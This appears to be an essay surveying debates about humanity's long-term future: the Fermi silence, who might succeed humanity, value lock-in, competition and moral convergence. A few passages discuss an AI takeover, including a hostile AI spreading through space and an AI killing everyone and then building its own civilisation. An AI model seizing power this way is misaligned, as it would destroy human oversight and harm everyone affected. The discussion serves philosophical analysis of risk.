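Wong and Bartlett propose their hypothesis to explain why we see no aliens. Civilisations that burn out disappear, and those that awaken no longer want to expand, so both are hard to detect. But seeing no aliens is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because we would also see none if life or intelligence hardly ever arose. The explanation also works only if almost no civilisations expand. If 1,000 civilisations had arisen close enough for us to notice their expansion, and each had a 1% chance of expanding, the chance that none expanded would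 be about 1 in 23,000. And if expanding civilisations fill the regions they reach, new observers can evolve only where none has arrived, so we would see no aliens nearby even if expansion were common elsewhere.

The same silence is relevant to the argument about speed through the idea of a "Great Filter", an obstacle that stops nearly all matter from developing into a civilisation that spreads through space. In the *Superintelligence 27* discussion, Kenzi Amodei raises this idea against Bostrom's judgement that the background risks are low. If the obstacle still lies ahead of us, our present situation may be more dangerous than it seems. The silence is poor evidence of danger from AI in particular, since a hostile AI could itself spread through space and be just as visible as its makers.

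### Who might come after humanity

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that human extinction might not leave our part of the universe empty. If most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a technological civilisation, because Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. If no other species did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle the region at some point.

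If both chances were 50%, human extinction would leave the region empty only a quarter of the time. Someone who expected the replacements to be as good as humans on average would value preventing extinction about 75% less than someone who had not considered them. Someone who expected humans to do better than the replacements would still have a strong reason to prevent extinction.

These probabilities are guesses. Over more than 500 million years of animal life, only one species that we know of has built a technological civilisation. A successor on Earth would also have to survive its own nuclear weapons and AI. If its chance of doing so were 50%, as on the slow path in the five-inventions example, the chance that another species both arose and survived them would be only about 25%. A catastrophe that destroyed most mammals along with humans would lower that chance further.

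An AI takeover would be different, because a successor would already exist. Even if the AI killed everyone, MacAskill thinks it would probably build a growing civilisation of its own. Preventing a takeover therefore mainly affects whether the future civilisation is ours or the AI's. Anyone who calls a takeover bad in the very long run has to judge that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours, not just that some civilisation is better than none. MacAskill suspects that most people would make that judgement, but argues that they then have no good reason to dismiss similar judgements about human powers, such as whether the long-run future would go better under American or Chinese dominance.

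## Whether a fixed future or an evolving one would be worse

Comparing a fixed future with an evolving one requires a judgement about values, as does comparing American, Chinese and AI-run futures. People who fear early lock-in think today's morality probably contains serious mistakes, which we need time to correct, while people who fear evolution think competition may destroy what is worth having before anyone can protect it. Hanson thinks both groups worry too much about descendants who differ from them.

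### Mistakes that lock-in would preserve

Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that these practices came from prevailing moral beliefs, not from a lack of resources, and that often even the victims did not see them as wrong. If a government had been able to lock in its values in 1700, it would probably have preserved several of these practices.

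Many moral views imply that something equally bad is happening now. Opponents of abortion count over 70 million wrongful deaths a year. People who give moral weight to animals point to the tens of billions that live miserably on farms. Cosmopolitans see a great wrong in the deaths of millions of children from easily preventable diseases. If even one of these views is correct, lock-in today would preserve a catastrophe.

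Lock-in might also remove the means of correcting mistaken values. MacAskill argues in his essay for Forethought that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to defend their views against opponents. A dictator can avoid hearing opposing arguments. MacAskill also thinks that people who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic.

But past progress supports keeping values open less than it seems to. We judge past changes in values by the values they produced, so history would look like progress whichever values had won. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, adds that some changes look like losses from certain points of view. If American women had continued to have at least four children on average, the country would now have over a billion people, and a utilitarian who wants as much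 total happiness as possible might regret that those extra people don't exist. Even if the progress was real, keeping values open makes further correction possible but does not ensure it, because what drove past progress may not work for the problems that remain. Oppressed groups won rights partly by protesting and going on strike, which chickens cannot do. Designers could also build digital minds that enjoy servitude and never complain.

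### How small the target is

MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as the best ones. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best future humanity could realistically achieve a value of 1. A future is worth ½ if it is as good as a coin toss between those two, and they call any future above ½ "mostly great".

They then imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom, without war or environmental damage. This society could still fall far short of ideal. It might treat digital minds as property, or give them votes and let humans lose control to a digital population that grows much faster. If happiness is all that matters, it might waste resources on art and achievement. If other things matter too, it might fill up with blissful minds that have no friends and know nothing. In every case the inhabitants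 might be content, so nobody would press for change.

In one model, a future's value is the product of five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so one flaw can spoil an otherwise good future. The average factor is ½, but the average future is worth only (½)⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than 99.9% of the others is worth about 0.48, and only about one future in 64 is worth at least half that.

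The result depends heavily on assuming that the factors are independent, but a society that reasons well about digital minds may also reason well about happiness. If all five factors rose and fell together, about 13% of futures would be at least half as good as the future at the 99.9th percentile. The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, because no factor can be negative.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's other argument examines moral theories directly. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Theories that put an upper limit on value can also be hard to satisfy. If such a theory counts good and bad things separately, using as little as one part in 10²² of all resources for bad things can be enough to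 keep a future from being mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse find only a small class of theories under which a wide range of futures would be mostly great, and they consider those theories implausible for other reasons.

Anyone who accepts the narrow target should prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of many futures that most people would call wonderful. People who would refuse that gamble may reasonably doubt that this scale measures what they care about. A low score also doesn't mean that life would be bleak. According to a comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, even a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one shouldn't be thought of as barren.

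If only a narrow range of possible futures would be good, any particular vision locked in now would almost certainly fall outside it. That is a reason not to lock one in, and equally a reason not to expect undirected evolution to lead to a good future.

### How much this century might settle

MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be, but now puts it at 5–10%. In *Better Futures* (2025), he compares two goals, using an 80% chance of survival and a value of 10% if humanity survives. Eliminating the risk to survival would gain 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best possible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%. This compares the size of the two problems but not how easy they are to solve, and he is less sure that anyone knows how to improve the long-run future.

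His estimate that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century is part of the same argument. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, with equal chances. A fall of a third would mean that by 2100 an informed observer would put the chance of an excellent future at about 79% or about 21%, which is a large shift but leaves both outcomes possible.

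By the same arithmetic, most of the fall in variance might come from something other than extinction or an AI takeover. Suppose there is a 20% chance of one of these, and that a tenth of surviving futures are worth 1 and the rest almost nothing. Learning whether humanity survives would then remove only about 2% of the variance. It would remove all the variance if surviving futures were equally good. MacAskill's estimate therefore relies on the claim that surviving futures differ enormously in value, and on his judgement that events such as the first claims in space will determine which of those futures occurs.

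### What competition might erode

An evolutionary future would not necessarily be bad, since evolution largely produced the present world, which contains many good things. But fitness and goodness are different properties, and Assadi thinks it would be strange if they matched perfectly.

Competition could still lose much of what is good even if fitness and goodness were fairly strongly related. Suppose the fitness and goodness of 1,000 ways of life each follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The fittest will typically be 3.2 standard deviations above average in fitness but only 1.6 above average in goodness, a level that about 50 of the 1,000 exceed. If only a narrow range of ways of life is good enough, competition would probably favor one outside it, even if it didn't produce the unconscious economy in one of Bostrom's scenarios. The researcher Allan Dafoe calls this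 kind of loss "value erosion".

MacAskill notes that refusing to lock in one's values can seem reckless. A democrat who leaves the future open risks an eventual fascist takeover. But a fascist can make the same argument about democracy, so if everyone acts on it, the outcome depends on who gains power first.

Assadi warns that attempts to stop value erosion might fail or do more harm than good. If competition determines history, deliberate efforts probably have little influence on it. A world government might have enough influence, but it would also make global tyranny possible. Assadi quotes the economist Caplan, who thinks such a tyranny could be unusually stable because its rulers would see no better way of life abroad and could let science stagnate without falling behind anyone. If a campaign for world government cut the chance of value erosion by five percentage points but raised the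 chance of permanent tyranny by two, it would be worthwhile only if tyranny were less than two and a half times as bad as erosion. Assadi suggests that encouraging agreements among many powers may be more promising.

### Descendants with other values

Hanson disputes the assumption that a future with unfamiliar values would be a loss. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he uses "genes" to mean whatever determines how our descendants behave, and says that for at least ten thousand years this has mostly been culture. Developers train AI to express human traits such as humour, friendship and respect for law, and AI will tend to pass these on to the systems it helps to build. He concludes that AIs will be our descendants, and that natural selection does not favour fighting one's descendants for being strange. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about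 cultural evolution, objects that the argument misses a basic distinction, because AI systems inherit ideas from us but no DNA. Even if Hanson is right about what selection favours, it doesn't follow that we should want the same thing.

Hanson (2025) makes a better argument, based on consistency, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want once it is powerful, and that a future built by such minds would probably contain little of value. Hanson replies that this reasoning would condemn any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones. Some defenders of the book say that AI would change much faster, but Hanson answers that how much the creatures experience matters, rather than how many years pass.

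In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases Hanson's debates with two people who worry about AI. The researcher Katja Grace suggests that people's practical values change while core values, such as enjoying life, stay much the same. Hanson asks how anyone could identify the core. A person might want a particular song to survive, or just hip hop, or just music, or just some activity that rewards skill and expression, and he sees no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace answers that people have a reason to preserve whatever they do value. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that most people in ancient Greece would, on reflection, approve of most later changes, including the end of slavery. Hanson replies that they might also object to our abandoning their gods, talking back to authority and caring more about romance than family.

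In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith argues that asking whether we are glad the Greeks did not fix our values is a poor way to judge whether they should have. Nearly everyone is glad to have the values they have, and beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that we had not interfered with theirs. He asks instead whether the Greeks themselves would approve of our values if they understood our reasons. If Aristotle would have come to reject slavery, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson, however, thinks reasoning has had little to do with how values change. Carlsmith points out that if so, we should expect future values to horrify us even on reflection, and that this is a strange reason to let them develop freely.

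Hanson thinks control would be worse. In a 2012 comment on the paper *Intelligence Explosion*, he warned that ensuring officially approved values would take global control strict enough to stop any team from creating descendants without them. In the debate with Grace, he adds that a civilisation afraid of change would have to stay in its solar system, where he expects it would slowly decay. He prefers a future that expands through space, even if its inhabitants are very strange to us. But Carlsmith notes that people can try to prevent a terrible future without fixing all of today's values, and can leave room for changes they would endorse.

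### Harmful drift

Hanson also thinks some changes in values are harmful. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares cultural evolution to a car that leaves the road when it goes too fast to steer. Three hundred years ago, he says, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that changed slowly, and war, famine or disease soon destroyed any that adopted harmful habits. Those cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones and then largely into a single elite culture. Cultures now rarely die, and activists change them quickly for reasons unrelated to survival. Hanson expects harmful habits to accumulate because there is less variety, weaker selection and faster change.

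Low fertility is Hanson's main example. If present trends continue, he expects population and the economy to shrink and innovation to stop. Small religious groups such as the Amish, who double about every 20 years, would then take over. A group of one million growing at that rate would reach eight billion in about 260 years. Hanson expects the new majority to become rich and peaceful and then start drifting too.

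Like Korotayev's forecast of a slowdown, this one assumes that artificial researchers will not replace human ones. The moral argument also uses "harmful" to mean bad for a culture's survival, which can differ from bad for its people. Farming, for example, spread although it probably made people's lives worse. Hanson replies that cultures that are bad at surviving disappear, so anyone with long-term aims needs their culture to last. That is true where fitter rivals can replace a culture, but a singleton without rivals could keep bad habits for a very long time. His diagnosis is therefore also an argument against locking in one uniform world culture.

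Every remedy Hanson considers has drawbacks. Dividing the world into isolated groups would restore variety but slow innovation, and reviving war and poverty would be terrible in itself. Competition among AIs could strengthen selection, but only if they were free to develop cultures independent of ours. In the interview *When Culture Stops Evolving*, he suggests "futarchy", a form of government in which betting markets predict which policies will achieve a society's goals, but people would still vote on those goals according to their values.

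### Keeping the procedure and changing the values

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose institutions that resist all change except through endorsed routes, such as voting or moral reflection. This would be a partial lock-in. For example, a constitution might let voters change any law but never abolish elections. MacAskill counts values that contain "a recipe" for their own revision among those that could last.

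Such a constitution still has to settle some moral questions in advance, including who may vote, which is hard to define if citizens can copy themselves, and which forms of persuasion count as manipulation. A mistake about either could determine everything that follows. Temporary commitments reduce the danger. For instance, a treaty on claims in space could expire after 50 years, although probes that had already left would be hard to recall.

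Ord proposes a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe and then take as much time as it needed to decide what to do with its potential. MacAskill now treats this as one version of what he calls "viatopia", a state from which society can reach a near-best future without knowing beforehand what that future is. A viatopia would probably have very low extinction risk, many competing moral views and careful procedures for large decisions. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill again argued against locking in today's best guesses, which may contain errors that we can't yet see.

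Hanson doubts that reflection would achieve much. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he questions whether expert deliberation has ever been a large force in moral change. He also thinks that people learn many things only by doing them. He says that engineers in 1960 probably would not have learned much if they had spent 20 years thinking about computers before building any more. A long reflection could partly meet this objection by letting small communities experiment, but some choices, such as how to divide the galaxies, cannot be tested on a small scale.

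Christiano proposes an arrangement that needs less of the central power Hanson fears. He would separate deliberation from competition by first giving people secure property and a good standard of living. Groups could then agree not to race ahead of one another or manipulate one another's thinking. Nobody would lose resources by thinking slowly, so each group could work out its values at its own pace.

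Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, worries that thinking would get worse without competition. Good habits of reasoning may have spread because societies that had them became richer or conquered others. Without that pressure, beliefs might drift like fashions, since people adopt many of them to impress their peers. This resembles Hanson's account of culture, except that the ability to notice mistakes decays. Dai guesses that more than half of the future's potential value will be lost because of poor deliberation.

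Christiano guesses that about 20% of the future's potential value would be lost. He attributes half of that loss to failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and thinks competition might prevent perhaps half of those. By his estimates, removing competition would therefore lose about 5% of the potential value. He sees little historical evidence of permanent decline, but few past societies were both rich and completely secure. He worries more that people will use AI to make bad beliefs permanent, and he leans towards restricting some kinds of binding commitment. Such restrictions would themselves be a limited form of lock-in, meant to keep people able to change their minds.

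### Whether reflection would converge

These proposals would work much better if careful thinkers tended to reach the same conclusions. Besides better evidence on disputed facts, Assadi gives two reasons they might. If there are objective moral truths, people might discover them as they discover the laws of physics. Even without such truths, people's values might converge once everyone had thought them through.

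In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse are more doubtful. They argue that people now agree about health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. With advanced technology, people could pursue their final aims directly, and a life designed for pure pleasure might look nothing like one designed to satisfy a person's wishes. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and views that are close now may end up far apart after much more of it.

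If moral truths exist, they might seem so alien that people would refuse to act on them or avoid learning them. If none exist, small differences in people's values could persist forever. Two people might both conclude that only happiness matters and still disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of mind should have them. If only a narrow range of futures would satisfy each of them, even that disagreement could leave both without most of what they wanted.

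AI advisers could simulate millions of years of reflection for everyone, but people would still choose how the reflection worked and whether to follow its conclusions. A believer, for example, might ask for advice that never questioned the faith. Great wealth might make people more generous once they had satisfied their own needs, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year.

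If reflection brought different people to the same values, it would matter much less who won power, and even a dictatorship might lead to a very good future. The main danger would be rulers who fixed their values before reflecting enough. If people still disagreed after reflection, who won could shape the future permanently, however wisely the winner thought.

Partial agreement might be enough for a mostly great future if groups can trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they cared about. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such bargains are the most likely route to a mostly great future, although threats could ruin them, for example if one group said it would create suffering unless the others met its demands. Bargains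 also require several parties with their own resources, so they would not be possible in a world under a single ruler.
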